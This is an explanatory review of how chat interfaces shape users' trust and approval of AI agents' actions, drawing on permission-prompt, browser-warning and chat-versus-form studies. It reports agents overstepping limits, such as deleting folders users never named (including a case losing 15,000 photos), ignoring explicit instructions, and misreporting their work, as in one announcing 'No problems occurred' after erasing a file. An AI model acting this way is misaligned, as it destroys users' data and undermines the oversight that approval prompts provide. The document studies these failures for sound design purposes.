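# How natural language interfaces change users' perception of risk in automated actions

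## What stands between a sentence in a chat and an action on a computer?

A natural language interface lets a person operate a computer by typing or speaking ordinary sentences instead of using buttons or exact commands. Many of these interfaces now connect to AI agents, which use software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. The user typically gives the agent instructions in a chat, and the software often asks for permission in the same conversation before a consequential step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was working.

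Deleting a folder does the same damage whether the owner drags it to a bin or agrees to its removal in a chat, but the two may not feel equally dangerous. Perceived risk is a person's own estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. It can be well above or below the actual risk.

### From request to deletion

Suppose a user whose laptop is nearly full types "free up some disk space" to an agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that receives the sentence. At its centre is a language model, which can only take in and generate text. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's sentence and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for one concrete operation. The harness carries out the operation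 and sends the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times in a session.

The user's sentence names no file, so the model's first tool call might measure the size of each folder. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, read-only commands run without the user's approval. Suppose the result lists a 40-gigabyte folder called `old-exports` among the user's downloads. The model then generates a second tool call with the command `rm -rf ~/Downloads/old-exports`. On Unix-like systems, `rm` removes files, `r` extends the removal to a folder and everything inside it, and `f`, according to GNU's *rm* manual page, prevents any confirmation prompt. The user never mentioned this folder, and the model inferred from its name and size that the user could spare it.

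Here the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt, where the user decides whether the tool call may run. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code reproduces a real one, with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`), the question "Do you want to proceed?" and a list of answers, including yes, no, and yes without asking again for commands of that kind. The prompt for the disk-space example might read "Remove old export files", with the `rm` command underneath. When the user chooses yes, the harness passes the command to the shell, the program that executes typed commands, and the shell runs it with the user's privileges. This deletes the folder, and the model generates a closing message that it has freed 40 gigabytes.

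Adding "but don't delete anything important" to a request only influences what the model attempts. It doesn't give the same protection as permission rules because, as Anthropic explains, the harness enforces those rules and the model does not. Among 290 public reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues counted 56 in which the model had failed to follow explicit instructions.

Some actions run without a permission prompt. Users can approve whole classes of commands in advance or turn the prompts off, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 other proposals for letting users set permissions. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans have started by default in a mode where a second model checks tool calls instead of the user.

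### The same deletion by hand

In a graphical interface, where the user works directly with windows, menus and buttons, the owner of the full laptop has to find the files first. Apple's *Delete files and folders on Mac* describes how the user then drags them to the Bin. A menu command can put them back until someone empties the Bin, and emptying it brings up a warning. Windows has a feature for freeing up space. Microsoft's *Free up drive space in Windows* describes how the user reviews categories such as temporary files and large or unused files, sees how much space each selection would save, ticks items and presses a button to clean up.

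Someone who types `rm -rf` by hand gets neither a list of the folder's contents nor a request to confirm. But they have had to type the folder's name, and they know, or should know, what the `r` and `f` flags do.

| Route | Who picks the files | What the user sees beforehand | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting files in a window | The user | File names, and often sizes or previews | The Bin, until someone empties it |
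| Typing the command | The user | The command as typed | Backups or recovery tools |
| Asking an agent that uses `rm` | The model | A description and the command | Backups or recovery tools |

Conversation accounts for only part of the contrast between the top and bottom rows. Files bypass the Bin because `rm` deletes them directly, and a developer could build an agent that moved them to the Bin instead. Graphical interfaces can mislead too. The older Windows cleanup tool has some categories ticked by default, and a Mac user can permanently turn off the warning. But in every version of the agent route, the agent picks the files instead of the user. The user no longer handles them one by one, so any checking they would have done along the way can only happen at the prompt.

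A case from February 2026 resembles the example. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, organise a family computer's desktop and delete "temporary office files". According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the agent deleted a folder of more than 15,000 photos, the deletion bypassed the Trash, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that still held the files. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes the agent's explanation that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. All of this rests on one user's account, and neither article mentions an approval prompt for the command itself. Davidov had agreed to delete a kind of file, described in words, but the command deleted a folder, whatever files it held.

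Zhong and colleagues found many similar cases. Deletions made up 39 percent of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they analysed, and where the outcome was known, 40 percent of the losses could not be fully recovered. People post such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures show how bad the failures are but not how often an agent deletes the wrong thing.

### Where ordinary language comes in

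Ordinary language enters the chain at three places: the user's request, the agent's account of what it is doing, and the permission request.

Requests typed in a chat are as vague as everyday speech. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A colleague would probably have asked which branches the user meant. In a graphical interface the question would hardly arise, because the user would have to select the branches.

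The agent's account is its running commentary on what it has found, what it will do next, and how its actions went. It reads like a firsthand report, but the model generates it the same way it generates everything else, and it can be wrong. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent announced "No problems occurred" right after erasing the contents of a file. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Anthropic's engineers withheld the agent's prose from the model that reviews its tool calls, so that the agent could not argue that model into a bad decision. A human reviewer, by contrast, normally reads the commentary before the command.

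The permission request combines fixed text from a designer with text from the model. The designer writes the question and the answer buttons. Anthropic's guide for developers shows that in Claude Code the one-line description is a field of the tool call, next to the command. The model fills in those fields, so it words part of its own request for permission. Designers can still make the rest of the request clear. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon's guidance for builders of such dialogs, recommends a plain title such as "Allow npm test?" for routine commands. Its example dialog for an irreversible action names the three databases to be deleted, warns that services still depend on two of them, and asks for additional written consent. On the laptop, a similar prompt would name the folder, give its size as 40 gigabytes, and say that there is no Bin.

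### Trust, reliance and wearing attention

In research on automation, trust is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when there is uncertainty and something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the system says or proposes. A user in a hurry may rely on an agent while trusting it little, pressing yes despite private doubts. Over-reliance is going along with a proposal that is wrong. Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's actual reliability, so someone who distrusts an excellent agent would be better calibrated if they trusted it more.

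Habituation means that people respond less to a prompt or warning because they have seen it many times. Consent fatigue, which writers on agents usually call approval fatigue, means that people answer permission requests less carefully because there are too many of them. The two tend to occur together but need different fixes. Changing how a prompt looks might regain a habituated user's attention, but a fatigued user needs fewer requests.

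In practice, habituation is hard to distinguish from well-earned trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents, over 11,429 reviews. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 percent fewer comments on individual lines. The paper attributes this to habituation. Two findings support that interpretation, since the typical change had not become smaller and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But reviewers who had correctly learned that the agent's work was sound would also approve more and comment less, so approval rates cannot show which explanation is right unless somebody knows which changes were bad.

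### Why one number is not enough

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, therefore gave participants a mix of requests whose status the researchers knew in advance, and measured two approval rates. The unsafe approval rate is the fraction of harmful or forbidden proposals that users approve. The second rate is the same fraction for harmless requests. An example with four invented users shows why both are necessary. Each user answers 100 approval prompts, of which 10 are harmful and 90 harmless.

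| Invented user | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Unsafe approval rate | Approval rate for harmless requests | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads each request | 2 of 10 | 86 of 90 | 20% | 96% | 94% |

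A user who refuses every request never approves an unsafe one, but the agent can do no work. A user who decides by coin toss approves about half as many unsafe requests as one who approves everything, without noticing anything about them. Only a user who reads the requests approves safe ones much more often than unsafe ones, and that gap shows that the user can tell them apart.

The last column is misleading because approving everything scores 90 percent, only four points below the careful reader. If one request in a thousand were harmful, approving everything would score 99.9 percent.

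### One hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that a request made as a remark in a friendly chat seems less dangerous than the same request in a system dialog, so users look less closely and approve more harmful actions. An experimenter could test this by showing two groups the same deletion request, with the same facts on the screen and the same number of earlier prompts, and changing only whether the request came in a chat. The hypothesis would gain support if the chat group rated the danger lower and approved harmful actions more often. That group would probably approve more harmless requests too, because people who feel less at risk approve any request more readily.

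Careless approval has other possible causes, and repetition is the most obvious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. Repetition would have this effect in any format, not only in chat. It also doesn't fully explain careless approval, because even early in a session the testers let most of the dangerous commands through.

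Perhaps users could not read the commands they were asked to approve. Zhong and colleagues point out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A short command can hide as much as a long one. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If unreadable technical content is the problem, the same command would be as misleading in a system window as in a chat, and a clear statement of its consequences would help in both. Clarity has limits, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) draws on earlier research showing that displaying a request does not ensure that users understand it.

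The remaining explanation is that users may approve requests without looking because they believe, correctly, that most are harmless. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many are clicking by reflex, though it grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The company published the figure while arguing for automatic review, and attentive users would also approve about 97 percent of requests if that share deserved approval. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes, which are also in ordinary language and in the same conversation. People often reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so this figure doesn't measure caution, but it is evidence against the idea that chatting with an agent simply makes users agree to whatever it proposes.

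Skipping a check can be reasonable. If a proper check takes 20 seconds and one request in a thousand is harmful, a user spends about five and a half hours checking for each harmful request. That is too long to protect a folder that a backup can restore in ten minutes, but worthwhile to protect 15 years of photographs with no backup. A user who types "free up some disk space" learns which of these is at risk only if the screen shows it clearly.

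## How much attention do people pay to permission requests, and does the wording matter?

Phones and browsers asked for permission long before agents did. Their users face an easier decision than the owner of the full laptop, because the request is usually about something familiar, such as a camera or a suspicious website. Even so, most people in the early phone studies did not read the request, and many who read it misunderstood it, although browser warnings were much more effective.

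### Reading and understanding on phones

In 2011 an Android phone asked for permissions once, before it installed an app. The user pressed "Download", saw a list of everything the app would be able to use, and could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. They hid their interest in security so that participants would not read more carefully than usual.

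The two methods gave very similar rates of attention. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 participants looked at them, another 10 skipped the list but knew it was there, and the remaining 10 had never noticed it. But people seem to exaggerate their caution in surveys. More than half of the online respondents claimed to have cancelled an installation because of its permissions, while only 5 of the 25 people interviewed could describe doing so.

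Each survey respondent also answered three questions about what permissions let an app do. Only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53 percent of answers were at least partly correct. But some of the mistakes were serious. The permission to place phone calls appeared under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". About 35 percent of respondents knew that it let the app make calls, and 32 percent thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. One person in the coffee shop saw a request to read contacts under the heading "Personal information" and concluded that the app would get their passwords.

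The wording already mattered, because broad headings made ordinary requests sound worse than they were. One might fear the opposite effect from a friendly chat. Felt and colleagues argue that the broad headings probably discouraged reading, because someone who believes every app gets dangerous powers has little reason to study any one list. They recommend that warnings describe a possible bad outcome instead of a technical resource.

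Android began asking for permissions at the moment of use in 2015, as iPhones had done since 2012. The user now sees a short question when an app wants access to the camera or the contacts, and can refuse that permission and keep the app. In *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) showed 359 people four of these dialogs each and asked what the app could do if the user agreed. Only 22 people (6.1 percent) got all four right.

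Understanding varied widely between permissions. On Android, 80.5 percent of answers about location were fully correct, compared with 8.3 percent for contacts. People generally did worst when one label covered several capabilities. Allowing an app to "make and manage phone calls" also let it read the phone's unique identification number, which it could use to track the owner, and 76.5 percent of respondents missed this. The dialog didn't mention the number, so reading more carefully would not have helped.

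Shen and colleagues also asked 1,200 people to respond to permission requests from invented apps. Those who understood a permission were mostly less willing to grant it. When a ride-sharing app requested calendar access, 56 percent of the iPhone users who understood the request agreed, compared with 66 percent of those who didn't. This is some evidence that people agree to less when they understand the request, although the difference was statistically significant in only three of six comparisons, and cautious people may simply try harder to understand.

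### Browser warnings that people obeyed

Users don't ignore everything that interrupts a task, although the phone studies alone might suggest that they do. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed 25.4 million security warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown during normal browsing. Malware warnings appear when a site may infect the computer, and phishing warnings when a site may be a fake meant to trick visitors. SSL warnings appear when the browser could not verify the site's identity. The table gives the share of warnings that users overrode to continue to the site.

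| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people chose not to proceed. The data came only from users who had agreed to share it, but Akhawe and Felt suspect that these users are, if anything, more likely than others to click through a dialog.

These warnings differ from the Android list in ways that probably explain much of the contrast. They fill the page and discourage the user from going on, whereas the Android list was one more step in an installation the user had already chosen. The malware and phishing warnings were also almost never false alarms. Users overrode SSL warnings more often, and those often result from nothing worse than a badly configured server. To that extent, users were responding sensibly to how accurate each kind of warning was.

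The gap between 33 and 70 percent for SSL warnings is harder to interpret. Chrome did not let users override the warning on some important sites, which could account for up to 15 points. Another likely cause is that Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. The same behaviour produces an override rate of 50 percent in Firefox and 90 percent in Chrome. Any approval rate, including the rate at which users approve an agent's requests, depends partly on which questions the software repeats.

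Making warnings harder to override seemed to have little effect. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox only one, yet Chrome's users got past more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click through whatever is left. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link on just 1.6 percent of SSL warnings. The main text of the warning may have had more influence. Chrome showed the specific fault there, and its users overrode 82 percent of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but 57 percent of those about an expired certificate. Firefox showed the fault only in a later dialog, and the type of fault made little difference to how often its users overrode the warning.

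Technically skilled users were not always more cautious. Firefox users on Linux overrode 34.8 percent of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for those on Windows, although using Linux doesn't prevent someone from typing a password into a fake site. The pattern did not hold for every warning, and an operating system is a crude measure of skill. But many people who use agents are programmers, and it would be unwise to assume that they are more careful than other users.

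Akhawe and Felt also compared their figures with earlier laboratory experiments, in which 55 to 80 percent of participants overrode a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of those experiments, 46 percent of participants said they continued because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Experiments can make people look more careless than they are when participants have nothing of their own to lose.

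### How repetition weakens the response

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, a thesis on attention to warnings, attributes habituation to the excessive use of security dialogs. When a sight or sound keeps recurring without consequence, the nervous system automatically responds to it less. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains, although they can still hear them if they listen. Similarly, a person may recognise a familiar dialog and press the usual button without taking in the words.

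People habituate to a particular stimulus, so changing it can bring back their attention. Someone who no longer notices the trains near their home will probably still look up at an unfamiliar whistle. For this reason, some warnings change their colours or layout each time they appear. Habituation is hard to study from clicks alone, because an attentive user and an absent-minded one may press the same button. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), combined brain imaging and eye tracking with field experiments to follow habituation over time.

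Consent fatigue, unlike habituation, comes from using up people's attention. Böhme (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, treats attention as a scarce resource that every needless request depletes. Economists would call this an externality, a harm that one party imposes on others without compensating them. A website owner loses little by adding another pop-up, but visitors may then have less attention left for a warning from their bank. Seeing the same dialog once a week for two years may thoroughly habituate someone without tiring them, while answering forty different dialogs in an hour may exhaust them without habituating them to any.

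Akhawe and Felt found that 47 percent of Chrome users who overrode an SSL warning decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47 percent of those who turned back decided within 3.5 seconds. Users also clicked fastest through warnings about the most common error, which Akhawe and Felt interpret as a sign of warning fatigue. Users may equally have learned from experience, if that error was the one that had most often proved harmless.

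One of the participants in the coffee shop used to worry about apps that asked for their location, but gradually stopped because so many of them asked. Unlike someone who doesn't see the request, this participant knew what the apps wanted, but had come to regard it as normal. Repetition can apparently also lower perceived risk directly, even in someone who still reads the requests. Repetition is a poor guide to risk in the case of location, because people seldom find out what happened to their data and can infer very little from the absence of visible harm.

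Chrome has tried to reduce fatigue by showing fewer prompts from websites that want to send notifications or learn the user's location. When the user will probably refuse, it shows a small label beside the address bar instead of the usual prompt. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with 40 million users in which quieter prompts cut refusals and dismissals by up to 30 percent, while the rate at which people granted permission fell by no more than about 5 percent. In the paper's own survey of 13,100 people, 84 percent considered the quieting at least moderately helpful. About half said they hadn't noticed the quiet prompt, which is a success here because a website gets no permission if the user doesn't respond.

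### What a change of words did

The largest experiment on tone, reported in *Trained to accept?* (2010), tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users were less likely to accept when the request was polite, although findings in social psychology had suggested the opposite. They were also less likely to accept when the button text made clear that the decision was voluntary. They were most likely to accept when the dialog resembled an end-user licence agreement, the legal text that people must accept before using a piece of software.

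The researchers attribute this to habit. Years of licence agreements had taught people to accept such dialogs, and the more a dialog looked like a licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. The researchers used response times and visits to the online help to tell considered answers from automatic ones. They think that politeness had a small persuasive effect, but that the effect of disrupting the usual routine outweighed it.

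In the one large test of courtesy, polite wording reduced consent, which counts against the idea that a friendly request lulls people into agreement. People who seek out a privacy tool may be warier than most, but that can't explain why the polite versions did worse, since the same kind of people saw every version. The experiment doesn't show that friendly requests are safe in chat interfaces, however. Courteous, optional-sounding requests were unusual in 2010 dialog boxes but are normal in conversations with an agent. If people agreed to legal boilerplate automatically because it was familiar, they might now do the same with friendly requests in a chat.

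Bongard-Blanchy, Sterckx and colleagues (2023), in *Analysing the Influence of Loss-Gain Framing on Data Disclosure Behaviour*, tested whether people share more data when a request emphasises what they would gain by sharing or what they would lose by refusing. A weather app, for example, could promise storm alerts to people who share their location (positive framing) or warn that people who refuse will miss the alerts (negative framing). The researchers gave 848 people positive, negative or neutral versions of app permission requests. The framing changed decisions only for the kinds of request that people could not easily understand. For those requests, negative framing made people more likely to share their data, and positive framing made them less likely to, possibly because it made them suspicious.

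The framing made no detectable difference when people understood the request. People seem to have relied on the tone when they could not judge the substance.

Shen and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result with negative messages. Their 1,200 respondents answered each request first as a phone would normally present it, then with an added line of information, such as whether the app would use the calendar while closed. Every unfavourable message led a significant share of people to switch from yes to no, but fewer than half of the favourable ones had a significant effect. Eight people switched from yes to no after a reassuring message about their location, perhaps because it reminded them that there was something to worry about.

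The two studies are compatible because a loss frame describes harm from refusing a request, while Shen's messages describe harm from accepting one. Shen and colleagues also changed the facts as well as the phrasing, since a rating of 2.1 gives users different information about an app than a rating of 4.8. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about the value of relevant information than about the effect of wording.

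Extra warning text may do nothing by itself. In *Studying the Effectiveness of Android Application Permissions Requests*, Benton, Camp and Garg ran two studies with online workers and found Android's permission requests ineffective even with an additional written warning. The number of times other people had downloaded the app strongly affected whether participants installed it. Yet when Shen's respondents were asked directly, they rated the share of other users who had granted a permission as the least helpful information they saw. People may follow others' choices more than they realise, although downloading an app is not the same as granting a permission.

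Many apps also give a reason for their request. Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2014) studied these explanations in *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior*. A reason helps users make a better decision if they weigh its content, but if any reason would satisfy them, it only makes them easier to persuade.

Elbitar's (2025) dissertation at Saarland University, *Understanding User Consent Choices*, provides evidence that people's decisions depend on whether a permission request gives a reason and how that reason is phrased. The first experiment varied when an app asked and whether it gave a reason. Its published title, *Explanation beats context*, indicates that the reason had more influence than the timing. For the second experiment, Elbitar collected explanations from real apps, sorted their sentences into types and tested combinations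 of them. Particular phrasings changed what people decided. Persuasive phrasings aren't necessarily accurate, though, and Elbitar warns that developers could use such explanations to manipulate people unless someone safeguards the explanations' integrity.

Users are badly placed to guard against this, partly because they often don't know who wrote the explanation they are reading. iPhones show the developer's reason for a request inside Apple's own dialog. When Shen and colleagues asked iPhone users who had written it, 47.5 percent said the system and another 7.2 percent didn't know. Some interviewees reasoned that developers could not have written the explanations because they looked the same in every app.

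A misleading reason can also come from outside the dialog. Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt*, written for the open-source project on which Chrome is based, describes websites that tell visitors to click "allow" to prove that they are not robots. The browser's prompt is accurate, but people approve it for a reason unrelated to what it grants. An agent's running commentary could also lead people to approve a request for the wrong reason, even without any intent to deceive.

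### From a fixed resource to a chosen action

Habituation is likely to do more damage with an agent's permission requests than with a phone's. A phone permission covers a fixed resource, such as the camera, so a person who has understood the request once can use that knowledge when another app makes it. An agent's request concerns an action that the model has just chosen. The box looks the same each time, but the command inside may be new, and a user who has stopped reading will miss the change.

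Android had a fixed list of 134 permissions at the time of the coffee-shop study, which was still too long for people to learn. Only 9 of the 25 participants could say correctly whether an app they used was able to send text messages. To rule it out, they would have had to know that a separate permission for texting existed. There is no complete list of the commands available to an agent, and people's expectations also help them less than they do with an app. Cao (2020) could ask 1,780 phone users in ten countries which permissions they expected an app to request, because an app usually has a recognisable purpose. A person who asks an agent to free up disk space may have no idea which commands that should involve.

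Chromium's guidance says prompts work well when users can judge whether the capability is useful to them, already have a fair idea of how it could be abused, and can easily see when it is in use. A video call's request for the camera easily meets all three conditions. An agent's request to run a deletion command meets the first, since the user asked it to free up space, but the obvious benefit may mislead the user because the harm depends on what is in the folder.

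Agents can also make requests far more often. Chrome's predictive system starts to quieten requests only for people who have seen at least four full prompts in 28 days, while an agent can produce four in a few minutes. An agent's developer can't simply hide them as Chrome does. Chrome quietens requests that people would probably refuse, so it is safe if nobody responds. But people approve nearly all of an agent's requests, and the work stops if they don't respond.

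An AI agent can make a far more specific permission request than a phone app. A phone user who shares their contacts with an app may be permitting years of access for purposes they will never see. An agent can ask for approval of a single command, at a moment when the user knows what the task is. That advantage depends on the user understanding the request and not choosing to approve all similar commands in future.

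Some of the best ideas for browser permissions are hard to apply to agents. Chromium recommends that websites obtain access through a choice the user would make anyway. For example, someone uploading a document picks it from a list of files, which lets the website read only that file, without a separate permission request that the user might ignore. But people use an agent largely to avoid picking the files themselves. Chromium also proposes a button with text that websites can't alter, such as "Use microphone", to protect users from misleading explanations. Browser designers can write that label because they know in advance what the button will do, but they couldn't do the same for whatever command an agent chooses next.

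## Do people trust the same system more when they reach it through a chat?

An agent, unlike a phone or a browser, usually asks for permission in a conversation. If chatting has already made users trust the agent more, they may check the request less carefully. To test this, researchers need to keep the system the same and change only how people reach it. *Personality over Precision* (2025) cites research in which people who used only ChatGPT reported higher trust than people who used only Google, despite inconsistent answers, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat because a chatbot and a search engine differ in much more than their interface.

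Most of the experiments that keep the system constant concern advice or searching for information. In the older ones, chat raised trust a good deal. In those using language models, people have mostly reported no extra trust in the chat, although in one experiment they were more likely to accept its mistakes.

### Investment advice from a form or a chat

A robo advisor is a program that asks investors about their finances and appetite for risk, then recommends a mix of investments. The questions usually come as an online form. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust*, Hildebrand and Bergner (2020) put the same questions into a chat and compared the two formats in four experiments with private investors.

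In the first experiment, 307 people used either the form, a plain chat with the same questions in the same order, or a friendly chat that added emoticons and replies such as "Great, thanks!" Afterwards they rated their affective trust, or trust based on felt warmth and care, on a scale from 1 to 7. The form scored 3.27, the plain chat 3.90 and the friendly chat 4.37. All three differences were statistically significant, and the change from the form to the plain chat accounted for a little over half of the total rise.

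One of the three items in these ratings was whether the system "displayed a warm and caring attitude toward me". A program that thanks people and shows them smiling faces will score higher on that almost by definition. The rise for the plain chat is more informative because nobody had made it friendly. Its average was still just below the middle of the scale, so people found it less cold than the form, but not warm.

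Participants also rated the company more highly after a chat. Their average rating of how much the firm cared about their welfare was 3.22 after the form, 3.75 after the plain chat and 4.03 after the friendly one. They had learned nothing more about the firm from the chat than from the form, so the change of interface had apparently improved their opinion of the firm's motives.

The other three experiments measured decisions, but they compared the form only with the friendly chat, so they can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of warmth.

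In one study, 309 people received 100,000 virtual coins and chose how much to put into the portfolio the system recommended. Chat users invested 62.7 percent on average and form users 55.7 percent. Among chat users, 19.4 percent invested everything, compared with 7.8 percent of form users. One participant, picked at random, would receive 1 percent of any profit in real money, and uninvested coins earned nothing. People could win money but not lose any, so investing everything was a sensible choice rather than evidence of recklessness.

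In the next experiment, with 154 participants, the system recommended the opposite of what each person's answers called for, so cautious investors got an aggressive portfolio and adventurous investors got a cautious one. In the chat, 73.4 percent of participants accepted the recommendation, compared with 40.0 percent of those using the form. The gap was similar for cautious investors (71.2 versus 38.0 percent) and adventurous ones (80.0 versus 44.0 percent).

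More people in this experiment accepted unsuitable portfolios when they used the chat. Nobody received a suitable one, so the experiment can't show whether the chat made people worse at telling good advice from bad or more willing to accept any advice.

The last experiment tested whether a warning helps. Hildebrand and Bergner led 259 investors to believe that an ideal portfolio held 30 percent in actively managed investments, which charge higher fees. The system then recommended holding more than that, without naming a figure. Half the participants also saw a prominent notice that an automated adviser might be programmed to serve the company's interests. The table shows the share of their portfolios that participants chose to put in actively managed investments.

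| Interface | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chat | 44.0% | 39.7% |
| Form | 33.0% | 32.5% |

The notice made no significant difference in either format. It was a general caution about the adviser's motives and did not mention the extra fees, so a warning about the particular recommendation might have worked better.

Hildebrand and Bergner attribute the decisions to affective trust because people who reported more of it followed the advice more closely. But in the experiments on coins and fees, participants rated their trust after they had decided, so those who had just handed over all their coins had a reason to say they trusted the adviser.

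People spent an average of 288 seconds in the chat and 162 seconds on the form, so haste is an unlikely explanation. The longer chat may have made people feel that the recommendation fit them personally, or made them reluctant to waste the effort they had put into answering questions.

Later evidence gives some reason to doubt that warmth alone changed the decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people made a yes-or-no decision before and after talking to an AI, and the researchers varied how warm the AI was and how far it tailored its answers to the context. Reliance was similar in every version. Between 38 and 44 percent of participants switched from approving to rejecting, which shows that a persuasive conversation can lead people to refuse something they would otherwise have approved. Only trust in the AI's competence predicted the final decision; other kinds of trust did not.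 All the participants used a chat, so the experiment doesn't compare chats with forms.

### A house search with good and bad recommendations

Whether extra trust does harm depends on how reliable the system is. *To Trust or Not To Trust* (Gupta, Basu and colleagues, 2022) varied both the interface and the quality of the advice. It analysed results from 228 of the 240 people recruited. Each participant played a student looking for a home in Delft, with a list of requirements that only one house in the database met.

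Participants gave their requirements either in a chat or through the filters of an ordinary web page, and the system recommended a house. They could submit that house or search the full list themselves. For half of them the system was accurate, meaning it found the right house if they entered everything correctly. For the other half it recommended a randomly chosen wrong house. Everyone did two searches, one easy and one hard.

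| Interface and system | Trust score (1 to 5) | Looked at all houses | Submitted the right house | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, accurate | 3.87 | 38% | 65% | 3.5 |
| Web page, accurate | 2.35 | 72% | 63% | 4.6 |
| Chat, inaccurate | 3.45 | 65% | 42% | 3.9 |
| Web page, inaccurate | 2.37 | 86% | 53% | 5.3 |

When the system was inaccurate, chat users trusted it more, looked through the full list less often and found the right house less often (42 versus 53 percent). The difference in finding the right house could be chance, with just over a hundred submissions in each group. The evidence that chat users checked the list less often is much stronger.

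When the system was accurate, chat users did just as well as web users even though they checked less. They opened the full list about half as often and took a minute less.

Chat users trusted the system clearly more when it was accurate than when it was always wrong, and the share who looked through the full list was 27 percentage points lower when it was accurate. Web users trusted the accurate and always-wrong systems almost equally, and the share who checked the list differed by only 14 points. Chat users' trust was better calibrated in this respect, but it was still too high for the always-wrong system, which scored above the middle of the trust scale.

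The trust score is a loose measure. Gupta and colleagues averaged 26 questions from a questionnaire about the quality of recommender systems, and they calculated satisfaction from a subset of the same questions, including those on ease of use and the adequacy of the interface. Someone who found the web page clumsy would get a low trust score even if they had no doubts about its recommendations. People evidently disliked the web page, which scored only about 2.2 out of 5 for satisfaction. Some of the gap of more than a point in "trust" is probably due to how pleasant the two designs were to use. This objection applies less to what people did, although a clumsy page could also affect how they searched.

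### Explanations from a language model

Neither of these chats worked like a modern chatbot, which can answer almost any question in fluent prose. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) included a chatbot that could. XAI, or explainable AI, is a set of methods for showing why a system made a particular prediction.

The 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. One group got the advice without explanation. The others could explore the same five kinds of explanation, such as which facts about the applicant had counted most. They used a dashboard, one of two scripted chats in which they mostly chose from buttons and menus, or free conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-4. One of the scripted chats also steered people back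 to the reasons they had given for their first decision.

The AI was right 70 percent of the time, which makes it possible to separate useful reliance from over-reliance. Useful reliance means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and over-reliance means switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one.

| How people got explanations | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
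|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

When the AI wrongly disagreed with a correct answer, people who talked to the language model kept their answer in only 11 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for dashboard users, a statistically significant difference. But the largest drop, from 57 to 29 percent, came from adding explanations in a dashboard, without any conversation. The scripted chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard. Taking turns with the AI therefore seems to matter less here than the quality of its prose or the freedom to ask it anything.

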